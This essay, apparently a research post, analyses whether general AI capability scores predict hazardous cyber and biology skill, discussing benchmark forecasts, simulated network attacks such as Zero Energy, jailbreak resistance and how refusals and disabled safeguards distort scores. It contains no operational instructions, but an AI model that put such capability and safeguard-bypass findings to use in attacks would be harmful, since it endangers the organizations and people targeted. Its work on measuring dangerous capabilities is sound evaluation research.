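The high-elicitation forecast was six points too high for SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low for Cybench. The 82% on Cybench matches the result Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5, which attempted 39 of the 40 tasks. If it had failed the remaining task every time, its score would still have been 80%. The RE-Bench result is far above the forecast, but it covers only five of the seven tasks.

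Pimpale and colleagues also predicted when models would reach 90%. They expected this in March 2026 for SWE-bench Verified, and CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April. They expected it in December 2026 for Cybench, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 93% in February 2026, ten months before the central estimate and two months before the interval began. Anthropic ran only 37 of the 40 tasks, and the score would have been 86% if the model had failed the other three. It is uncertain exactly when models passed 90%, but the Cybench forecast was clearly too slow.

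The two misses in the high-elicitation forecast point to a problem in the conversion step. If general capability had simply risen faster than expected, scores on both benchmarks would have exceeded the forecast. One was above and the other below, so at least one of the two conversion curves must have been wrong. The Cybench curve is the more likely one. Pimpale and colleagues had noticed that the best public Cybench results were hardly better than those from their own simple set-up, and suspected that few people had yet tried hard to get good scores. A curve fitted to low-effort results will underestimate the scores that more effort can produce.

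The survey respondents' forecasts missed in the same directions, by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and 20 on Cybench. Some respondents had not extrapolated the existing trend, and many expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, also overshot on software, predicting 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's own *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Since people using other methods made similar errors, the method of Pimpale and colleagues is unlikely to be the only cause.

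The low-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified failed more badly. In February 2026 the benchmark's organisers published results using the same prompt for every model, and Willison noted that Claude Opus 4.5 came top. It scored 76.8%, according to gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026), against a forecast of 54%. The set-up was similarly plain to the one in the forecast, though not identical, and gave models little more than a command line. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a gap of 33 points between simple and elaborate set-ups, but for Opus 4.5 it was about four.

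A likely reason is that developers had by then trained models to plan, check and correct their own work, which earlier models did well only with special software around them. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that such models could make their forecasts too conservative, because almost all their data came from models that predated long chains of reasoning.

### Hazardous knowledge as one more benchmark

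An earlier study, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), directly measured the link between general capability and dangerous knowledge as part of testing whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability. It gave each model a "capabilities score", which was the model's value on the first principal component (PC1) of 12 ordinary benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. PC1 explained 70.8% of the variance among 26 chat models. The study then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capabilities scores and their scores on each safety benchmark.

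One of those benchmarks was WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. The published correlations are negative because Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model. They reversed the scale on WMDP, so a model that answers more of the hazardous questions correctly gets a lower safety score.

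| Safety score on WMDP, correlated with | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities score | −87.5% | −81.1% | −86.0% |
| Training compute | −91.1% | −83.0% | −85.7% |

More capable models tend to have more hazardous knowledge. With the sign reversed so that positive values show this relationship, the correlation between hazardous knowledge and general capability is 0.875 in biosecurity, 0.811 in chemical security and 0.860 in cybersecurity.

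We can judge whether these correlations are unusually high by comparing them with those of ordinary benchmarks. Ren and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.675 between pairs of capability benchmarks. If every pair of the 12 benchmarks had that correlation, PC1 would explain about 70% of the variance, and each benchmark would correlate with PC1 at √0.70, or 0.84. In these data, hazardous knowledge therefore followed the general score about as closely as academic subjects like mathematics or medicine did.

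The sample and the test both limit how far this result extends. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.86 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.71 to 0.94. The compute row covers only the 21 models with known or estimable compute, so small differences between the rows mean little. The models ranged from a half-billion-parameter Qwen to the much larger Mixtral 8x22B, and such a wide range makes high correlations more likely. WMDP tests whether a model can pick the right answer from a list, which is much easier than guiding someone through a laboratory procedure.

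In the same study, Chatbot Arena ratings correlated with the capabilities score at only 0.62, presumably because people also vote for answers that are friendly or well laid out. A forecast based on Elo is therefore a weak test of the general factor. One based on PC1 or the ECI might have done better on Cybench, though it would still have needed a good conversion curve.

### How much error a high correlation leaves

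A correlation of 0.9 sounds close to perfect, but it leaves a lot of room for error. The share of variance that one measure explains in another is r², which is 81% here. The remaining 19% is variance that general capability doesn't explain. Taking the square root turns it back into a spread:

unexplained spread = √(1 − r²) = √(1 − 0.81) = 0.44 standard deviations

The standard deviation of the residuals is therefore nearly half that of the original scores. If a model is one standard deviation above average in general capability, the best guess is that it is 0.9 standard deviations above average in the dangerous skill. The 95% range around that guess runs from about 0.05 to 1.75, from barely above average to among the best. At r = 0.86, the value Ren and colleagues found for cybersecurity, the standard deviation of the residuals is 0.51 times that of the original scores.

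The correlation itself also shrinks when we compare only models of similar ability. Let u be the spread of general capability within the smaller group, as a fraction of the spread in the full sample. If the conversion line and the unexplained spread stay the same, the correlation within the group is:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.9 and u = 0.3, this gives a correlation of 0.27/0.51, or about 0.53. The general score then explains only 28% of the variance, because differences in general capability have shrunk to 30% of their former size while the unexplained differences have stayed the same.

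The published Cybench results are consistent with this. LLM Stats' *CyBench* lists xAI's Grok-4.1 Thinking at 39%, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82%. Differences in general capability or in how each company ran the test may explain some of the gap, but 43 points is far more than a forecaster would expect between two frontier models released in the same season.

Even when the correlation is smaller, the typical error in the forecast for any one model is still 0.44 standard deviations of the full sample, whichever group the model belongs to. Restricted range is therefore a serious problem for ranking rival models but a much smaller one for estimating when the frontier as a whole will reach a given level of skill.

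For that purpose, it helps to express errors in time. On the invented benchmark with α = 0.1 and D = 160, a model with an ECI of 150 should score 27%. If the forecast is off by up to five ECI points in either direction, either because the projected ECI is wrong or because the model is unusually good or bad at hacking for its general level, the predicted score ranges from 18% to 38%. At 15 points a year, five points equal four months of progress, so models would reach 50% in four to 12 months instead of eight.

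The error in time is more useful because it doesn't depend on how steep the benchmark's curve is. If the invented slope were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the central prediction would be 12% and the range 5% to 27%. The predicted score would look much less certain relative to its size, but the timing error would still be four months.

An error in the estimated rate of progress shifts the forecast date more when the threshold is further away. If the frontier gained 20 points a year instead of 15, it would reach 50% on the original benchmark after six months instead of eight, a difference most planners could tolerate, but it would reach 90% after 19 months instead of 26.

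### When the forecast fails

All these calculations depend on two assumptions that could be wrong: that future models will follow the same conversion curve as past ones, and that a higher benchmark score means more danger.

Saturation is the easiest failure to see. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached 93% on Cybench in a single attempt per task, and 100% with 30 attempts, Anthropic declared the benchmark saturated. *Cybench*, a summary of Anthropic's later results on a set of 35 tasks, reports a perfect score for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so we can't tell from it whether one is a much better hacker than the other. Even before scores reach the ceiling, small differences in score start to represent large differences in capability. On the invented curve, going from 50% to 58% takes about two and a half months of progress, while 90% to 98% takes nearly 14.

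Near the ceiling, details of the test can also matter more than differences between models. Anthropic has reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82% on 39 Cybench tasks, 79% on 37 and 89% on 35, which is about 32, 29 and 31 tasks solved. Removing tasks can't by itself raise the number solved from 29 to 31, so between the last two results Anthropic must have swapped tasks, changed the set-up or had different luck. The ten-point gap between those two results is as large as many gaps between one model and its successor.

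The general score can saturate too. PC1 stops distinguishing between models once they all do well on the tests used to compute it. Elo has no ceiling, but each rating depends on the other models in the pool, so a rating of 1,400 next year may not indicate the same ability as it does today.

Changes in elicitation can shift the conversion curve even if the model stays the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' simple set-up, and 62.2% with the best public one. The study's limit of two million tokens (pieces of text) per run is also small by current standards. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, its analyses used tens of millions of tokens and some sessions lasted days.

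The number of attempts also matters, and a forecast that doesn't state it is hard to check. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a system on each independent try, its chance of succeeding at least once in 30 tries is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. An attacker who can try repeatedly without getting caught cares about the 79%. But an average of 5% could also mean that the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the rest, so extra attempts wouldn't help. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that the standard ways of extrapolating from a few attempts to very many have statistical flaws, especially when data are scarce, and developed a more reliable method.

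Tests usually record a refusal to write an attack as a failure, so a skilled model that refuses can look unskilled. Anthropic watched for this when it tested Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks and saw no loss of performance. Outside testers may find it harder to tell whether refusals have lowered a score. SecurityWeek reported in July 2026 that safety filters in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 block requests such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), and that Anthropic's own apps then pass the request to the older Opus 4.8. Someone who tested Opus 5 through those apps could be measuring the older model. Biology tests have a similar problem, since many of their questions resemble requests that developers train models to refuse.

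A dangerous skill that a model refuses to use is still a risk if users can get around the refusals. Ren and colleagues found correlations of −0.28 to −0.43 between general capability and resistance to three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). The more capable models in their sample were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak. Those models are old and safeguards have changed since, but a general score was a much better predictor of what a model knew than of what it could be tricked into revealing.

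Developers' training choices can also make a model better or worse at a dangerous task than its general score predicts. Anthropic says it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive cyber tasks. According to SecurityWeek, the model finds vulnerabilities at nearly the rate of Anthropic's Mythos 5 but is considerably worse at turning them into working exploits. A forecast from general capability would probably have overestimated its exploit skill. Heavy training on exploits would cause the opposite error, which is worse for anyone relying on the forecast as a warning, because the model would gain the skill before the predicted date.

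Training on the benchmark, or on very similar material, can raise the score without much improving the underlying skill. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* proposes checking for this by comparing benchmarks and looking for scores that rise suspiciously after a test's release.

Finally, a proxy benchmark may stop short of the step that makes a skill harmful. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets through the successive stages of an attack on known software flaws. Anthropic reports that all the language models tested could trigger the flaws, but only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress at the next stage, inside a protected area of the program. A test that ended with triggering the flaw would have given a harmless model and a dangerous one similar scores.

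Proxies can also overstate real ability. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog cites a METR finding that project maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. According to the same comment, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon falls from about 50 minutes to about eight when maintainers judge the work.

The survey's forecasts were fairly accurate on most benchmarks but less accurate on a question closer to actual harm. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high during 2025, and OpenAI did raise it. One such outcome is weak evidence against a 30% forecast, but the respondents' written reasons are more informative. Many correctly doubted that models would invent truly new threats, but they also didn't expect models to give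 non-experts meaningful help with known ones. None of the survey's five benchmarks measured that kind of help.

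## How well general capability has predicted cyber skill

Hacking is a good test of these forecasts because a computer can check whether an attack on a practice system worked, and because many models have scores that can be compared. Until early 2026, cyber skill seems to have risen at about the same pace as general capability. Then in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a level of cyber skill months sooner than the earlier trend implied.

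### How Epoch AI built the Cyber ECI

The general ECI includes almost no cyber tests, so Epoch AI had to add some to calculate a cyber score. The first version of that score, in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), used about fifteen benchmarks. Most measure how well a model can exploit security flaws. They run from short hacking exercises to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must complete a whole attack. Several come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests frontier models. Only one, from Microsoft, is explicitly about defence.

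The current version of the cyber index adds 34 cyber benchmarks to the general ones. Epoch AI fits them all together, which puts their difficulties and slopes on one scale. It then scores each model from its cyber results alone, as it does in other domains. The general ECI includes almost no cyber scores, so its agreement with the cyber index is better evidence of a real link than its agreement with the Math ECI.

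The data are uneven. Epoch AI read some scores off published charts, and the number of attempts varies from one per task on Cybench to 16 on OpenAI's ranges. Some tests include tasks that no model could complete. ExploitGym contains 898 real software flaws, but its creators estimate that only 60–70% of them allow the kind of attack the test requires. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as a perfect score, so a model that succeeds on 292 flaws scores 50% instead of 33%.

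The Cyber ECI can show whether a single model has jumped ahead of the cyber trend. Because Epoch AI rescaled the index, it can't be used to tell whether cyber skill has outpaced general capability over several years.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 against the trend

Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released at about the same time, was about three months ahead (one to five). Extending the trend from early 2025 would have predicted Mythos Preview's level of skill in November 2026, not April. Both models were probably ahead of the trend, but the wide intervals leave the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 uncertain.

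Some people had seen no lead for Mythos Preview, partly because two versions of it were in circulation. The first tests used an early checkpoint, saved before training had finished, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives scores on AISI's expert-level exercises of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, both well above GPT-5.4's 52.4%.

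The version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulation of an attack on a company, in six of ten attempts. The early checkpoint had completed it in three, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Chance could easily produce that difference in so few attempts. But the April version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, which it did in three of ten attempts.

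### Whether general capability jumped too

If Mythos Preview had been seven months ahead on everything, its general score would have predicted its cyber skill. The early checkpoint has too few general benchmark results to have a general ECI. Anthropic evaluated Mythos Preview with its own version of the index, but the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe that version as mixing public and internal benchmarks, so its values aren't comparable with Epoch AI's.

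The best public stand-in for Mythos Preview is Claude Fable 5, from June 2026. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and found it only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tasks. ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 led the general ECI in June with a score of 161, one point above GPT-5.5 Pro.

Mythos 5's ECI of 161 was about what the general trend predicted. GPT-5 was released in August 2025 with an ECI of 150, and ten months of growth at 14 points a year would bring that to about 162. On cyber tasks, though, Mythos 5 beat a model that had been seven months ahead of the trend two months earlier, so Mythos 5 was at least five months ahead. Most of the jump therefore looks specific to cyber.

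This comparison is rough because it bases the general trend on a single model, and Fable 5's safeguards may have lowered its score on some tests. If Mythos Preview's true lead was three months, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, the same reasoning shows only that Mythos 5 leads by at least one month.

Anthropic's own tests also suggest a jump specific to cyber. In June, it judged that Mythos 5 was far better than Claude Opus 4.8 at developing exploits, but on the expected trendline for automated AI research. Anthropic again reported its strongest cyber results so far for the next version, whose ability to speed up AI research stayed on trend.

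### Building exploits and finding flaws

An attacker has to find a vulnerability, a flaw in some software, and then develop an exploit for it. Most of the benchmarks in the Cyber ECI measure exploit development, so Mythos Preview's seven-month lead is mainly in that skill. Much of the lead comes from large gains on four sets of tests, including ExploitGym and AISI's ranges. In Anthropic's tests on real software, Mythos Preview also often produced a serious kind of exploit that earlier models rarely managed.

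The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is harder to interpret because there is no unsaturated public benchmark for it. Epoch AI instead counted the serious vulnerabilities reported at 21 organizations. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, when it reached about 3.6 times the 2025 level. The rise coincided with Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in credits to secure their software. If an older model finds flaws in proportion to how much code it searches, it could produce the same rise by searching 3.6 times as much code.

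Some evidence suggests that older models were already good at finding flaws. AISLE, a security startup, claims that small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview, although recognizing a known flaw may be easier than discovering it. In curl, a heavily audited code library that several AI scanners had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. But curl may have had few flaws left to find, in which case even a much better model would have found little.

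Higher spending probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. XBOW, a security company that tested Mythos Preview, reported that the model was unusually precise for the number of tokens it used and missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch AI notes that on a private Anthropic test of both finding and exploiting flaws, Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 61.5%.

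Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws lies mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. Skill at writing exploits helps, because building a working exploit shows that the flaw is real. This could save a lot of staff time at a company with thousands of reports to check, even if the model finds few flaws that older models would have missed.

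### Doubling times

AISI avoids Epoch AI's rescaling by measuring cyber skill as a time horizon, like METR's but for an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes, meaning it was estimated to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the estimate for the period since late 2024 had fallen to 4.7 months. The horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 a year at the slower rate and 5.9 at the faster one. Leaving out any single model moves the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

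Before Mythos Preview, general capability and software skill were growing about as fast as cyber skill, though the tests are so different that the comparison is only rough. When the ECI launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that ratio held, growth of 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tasks, at the same 80% success rate.

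Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both of AISI's cyber trends. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's software results shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months, and the general ECI kept rising at about 14 points a year. This again suggests that the jump was larger in cyber than elsewhere, but AISI's exercises were too easy to show how much larger. Only six exercises would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or part of a new, faster trend.

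The token limit also affects these estimates. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per exercise so that results stay comparable over time. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI later found that raising such limits changes both how capable each model looks and how fast frontier models seem to improve.

### From no success to complete success on Zero Energy

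AISI responded by building harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) describes AISI's hardest range so far. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The model has to gain administrative control of the research systems without hints.

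| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of an unrelated technical fault. AISI, which built the test, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

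In the comparison in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Mythos 5. Its general capability was probably not far below GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-5.5 Pro had an ECI of 160 in June, and GPT-6 Astra had 166 in September. OpenAI released Sol between the two, so the general gain from Sol to Astra was probably at most six points, or about five months of progress.

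A modest gain in capability can have a large effect on a test that gives no credit for partial progress. If an attack has 30 steps and a model has an independent 90% chance of completing each one, it will finish the whole attack about 4% of the time. If the chance per step follows the ECI's curve with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, a gain of six ECI points would raise that chance to 97% and the chance of finishing to 39%. The success rate would rise about ninefold without a special leap in cyber skill.

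This doesn't fully account for Zero Energy. A model that succeeds 39% of the time would almost never solve 11 runs in a row, and even at 76% it would do so only 5% of the time. Cyber skill may have risen more than general capability, or a small gain may have let the model recover from mistakes that used to end a run. The invented attack doesn't allow for that kind of recovery because its steps are fixed, but a model in Zero Energy can go back and try something else.

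Tests with more gradual scoring show a large but incomplete improvement. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attack scenarios, rose from 27% with Sol to 59% with Astra. On Irregular's tests against real software and hardware, success rose from 14% to 63% on the "Easy" challenges and from 17% to 39% on the "Hard" ones, but neither model solved an "Elite" challenge.

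Whether general capability predicts the CyScenarioBench gain depends on the benchmark's slope, or how steeply scores rise with ECI. Moving from 27% to 59% takes about 6.5 ECI points at a slope of 0.21, which is close to the gain in general capability, but 17 points at WeirdML's slope of 0.08. A forecaster needs a good estimate of the slope before calling such a gain surprising, and new benchmarks rarely have enough results for one.

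Zero Energy was also easier than AISI had intended. A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start, though they still had no login details. The result is better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can get in from outside. If Sol started from the same position as Astra, the error can't explain why Astra succeeded and Sol failed. AISI plans to correct the error and to test starting points inside and outside the network separately.

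AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the simulated company had automated protection but no security staff to respond to an attack. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI regards its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", since more computing or human guidance might improve the results. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, 29 times the token limit in AISI's time-horizon tests.

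### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI's risk ratings divide this gradual rise in skill into categories. OpenAI had rated Sol and earlier models no higher than "High" for cyber. A model reaches "Critical" if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

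In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra met this definition. It later confirmed that Astra did, and strengthened its protections against both misuse and harmful actions by the model itself. AISI's researchers concluded that the Zero Energy results supported the rating for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). A rise of about six points or less in general capability thus accompanied a move into OpenAI's most serious category. No one could have predicted from the ECI values alone which model would reach "Critical", because the index does not estimate where that threshold lies.

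### By-product or targeted training

According to The Decoder, AISI regards the cyber gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as a by-product of broader progress in autonomy, reasoning and coding. On this view, a model that writes good code and can work on a problem for hours will also be a good hacker. This helps explain why two developers reached similar levels of cyber skill within weeks of each other, although both could also have started training on cyber tasks at about the same time.

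AISI's tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, suggest that long attacks require abilities that short exercises don't measure. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the best closed models on short cyber tasks but about seven months behind on The Last Ones, a long simulated attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse than the older Sonnet 4.5 on the simulated attack. The tests don't show whether the models lack cyber skill or the ability to keep a long plan on track.

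Claude models are usually strong in software engineering, which may explain part of Mythos Preview's cyber lead. But Fable 5.1's three-point advantage in software engineering equals only about two and a half months of progress, much less than the seven-month cyber lead. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run even though its software score is below its general score, so a model doesn't need unusual strength on software benchmarks to achieve such a result.

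At OpenAI, cyber skill has moved quickly from restricted models to general products. In August the company gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, which Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes as a more permissive version of Sol. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI later limited its most capable cyber model to approved security teams, then released general models with comparable capabilities for public sale two weeks later. Because the specialized model's advantage disappeared within two weeks, it is weak evidence that cyber skill depends on specialized training, though the general models may have had the same training.

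Developers' statements about training are more useful when they are about skill than when they are about refusals. OpenAI says that new training methods helped Astra refuse 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, up from 59% for Sol. That training makes the model refuse more often but doesn't change what it can do with the safeguards off.

Claude Opus 5, which wasn't directly trained on offensive cyber tasks, is a more informative case. It nearly matches Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but not at exploiting them. We would expect this pattern if finding vulnerabilities depended largely on general coding ability and exploiting them required specific practice. The pattern also fits Mythos Preview, which showed a clear jump only in exploit development. Still, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may differ in size and in much of their other training, so the comparison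 doesn't isolate the effect of offensive practice.

AISI plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy, which could help explain Astra's success. Fable 5.1 was only two ECI points behind GPT-6 Astra in September. If its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, also solved the range in nearly every run, general capability would seem to predict this kind of attack skill well. If Mythos failed repeatedly with the same tools and budget, Astra's success would more likely be due to something particular to OpenAI's training.

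## How well general capability has predicted hazardous biology skill

Biology has no safe equivalent of the practice networks used to test hacking, so evaluators test a series of skills that are increasingly close to real harm: recalling facts, solving laboratory problems, doing the computational parts of a project, and helping a person succeed with laboratory bench work. Scores on the earlier skills have risen with general capability. The link is much harder to establish for the later skills, and the best evidence on bench work comes from a single trial with models from 2025.

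### From textbook knowledge to laboratory problems

Recalled knowledge follows the general score closely, as Ren and colleagues found with the multiple-choice questions of WMDP. But a person can know a lot of biology and still be unable to work out why an experiment failed. SecureBio, an organization that tests AI models for biological risk, has therefore built harder tests. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, describe a shift from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it expands people's ability to do harm. Four of SecureBio's tests use written questions:

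- The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions on practical virology, especially on troubleshooting experiments. It leaves out overtly hazardous material.
- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs.
- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) asks similar practical questions about a few pathogens of particular concern.
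- World Class Bio (WCB) has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists possess.

In April 2026, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on VCT in SecureBio's testing, a record at the time. The expert baseline is 21.6%, and the model outscored every human specialist who had taken the test. Specialists often answer only some of the questions, so the comparison with any one person is rough. Comparisons with experts also can't show further improvement once a model beats all of them. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* lists this limit among the field's most pressing problems.

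### The Bio Capabilities Index

SecureBio publishes its scores on a dashboard that covers more than three years of models from nine companies. The dashboard includes a Bio Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as the ECI.

SecureBio runs all models through one standardized process, which removes a large source of confusion when comparing scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked developers' own reports against STREAM, a list of what such reports should disclose. For any one test, the Gemini 2.5 Pro report met at most 5 of 19 criteria, even partially, and the Claude Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23. Developers also used different variants of VCT, so their published scores may not be comparable.

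SecureBio reported in its launch announcement that biology capabilities continue to rise, but it didn't compare its index with the ECI. Such a comparison would need to show more than that both indices rise over time. Suppose both gain 14 points a year for three years, and each model departs from each trend by a random amount with a standard deviation of three points. The two indices would correlate at about 0.94 even if the departures were unrelated. If they were unrelated, a model that was unusually capable for its release date would be no more likely than any other to be unusually good at biology for that date.

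Comparing models released at about the same time, as in Krakauer's correction for release dates, is more informative. The general capability and biology indices would also need a common scale. Without one, a model that scores 160 on the first and 155 on the second can't be said to have a five-point weakness in biology.

### How refusals distort the scores

A biology index also has to account for refusals. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of HPCT questions, and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of them and over half of the MBCT questions. GPT-5.5 refused almost no HPCT questions and scored 64.7%. The other two models scored higher on the HPCT questions they answered, but each answered a different and smaller set.

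An evaluator can count a refusal as a wrong answer or leave the question out, and either choice can give a misleading score. For example, a model might be able to answer 60 of 100 questions correctly but refuse 35 of them, including 14 of those 60. It would then get 46 of the other 65 right. Counting refusals as errors would give a score of 46%, and leaving them out would give 71%, compared with the 60% it could answer correctly.

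SecureBio's refusal-corrected score leaves out the questions a model refuses, which works well if those questions are about as hard as the rest. A very high refusal rate also makes the score imprecise. If a model refused 90% of a test as long as VCT, only 32 questions would remain, and chance alone could move a score near 60% by about 17 points in either direction.

The refusal rates put limits on the error. GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% on the WCB questions it answered and refused about 16%. Its score on the whole test would have been 48% if it had got all the refused questions wrong and 64% if it had got them all right. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% and refused 4.9%, so its score on the whole test would have been between 51% and 55%. Either model could therefore be the better one, and GPT-5.5's lower published score doesn't show that OpenAI's newer model has lost specialist knowledge.

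A model can also refuse a task and still help with it. In some of SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.5 refused and then gave an "alternative" that partly or fully completed the original task. Counting every refusal as a failure would underestimate how much help a user could get from the model.

A developer can change a model's refusal rate quickly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a version with OpenAI's biological filters switched off, which refused only 2.1% of requests in a task about evading the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. About a week after SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version with the same underlying model that refused all of them. To measure skill separately from willingness, SecureBio also tested a "railfree" version without biological safeguards. Outside evaluators can test such a version only if the developer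 cooperates.

### Computational work by agents

To test the parts of a biology project that happen entirely on a computer, SecureBio gives agents tools and a task. Its ABC-Bench combines biology with programming. For example, a model may have to write code for a laboratory robot. ABLE has nine protein design tasks in which a general model has to use specialized biological models.

GPT-5.5 had the best score on VCT, which tests practical knowledge, but did not set a record on any of the three ABC-Bench tasks, which require applying that knowledge. It reasoned well about biology but sometimes made simple errors, such as submitting incorrectly indented code. It refused so often on most ABLE tasks that SecureBio could draw few conclusions.

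GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, did well on ReproBAIT, a newer test in which an agent has to rebuild a published biological AI tool using only the scientific papers about it. The railfree version scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, beating the published baseline on some. Rebuilding an AI tool is largely software engineering, so we would expect general capability to predict this result fairly well, but for the same reason the result is weaker evidence about biology.

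### GPT-6.2 Astra across domains

GPT-6.2 Astra is a useful test of whether biology skill rises with general capability, because outside evaluators examined it in several domains. Epoch AI's Kelly Hong reports that it and Claude Fable 5.2 lead the general ECI. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places it five points above GPT-6 Astra on a separate general index, which uses a different scale from the ECI. However, SecureBio found "mixed changes" in biology and no distinct step up.

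The results in OpenAI's own safety report are also uneven. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed them domain by domain, and the table combines some of those results with outside evaluators' findings.

| Domain | Change from GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | Up five points on Artificial Analysis' index | – |
| Cyber | Solved Zero Energy in 15.4 hours instead of 42.6, but no improvement in Irregular's tests | Critical |
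| Biology | Up about three points on VCT and slightly on HPCT, down on MBCT and WCB | High |
| AI research | A "huge jump" in speeding up the training of a small language model | High |

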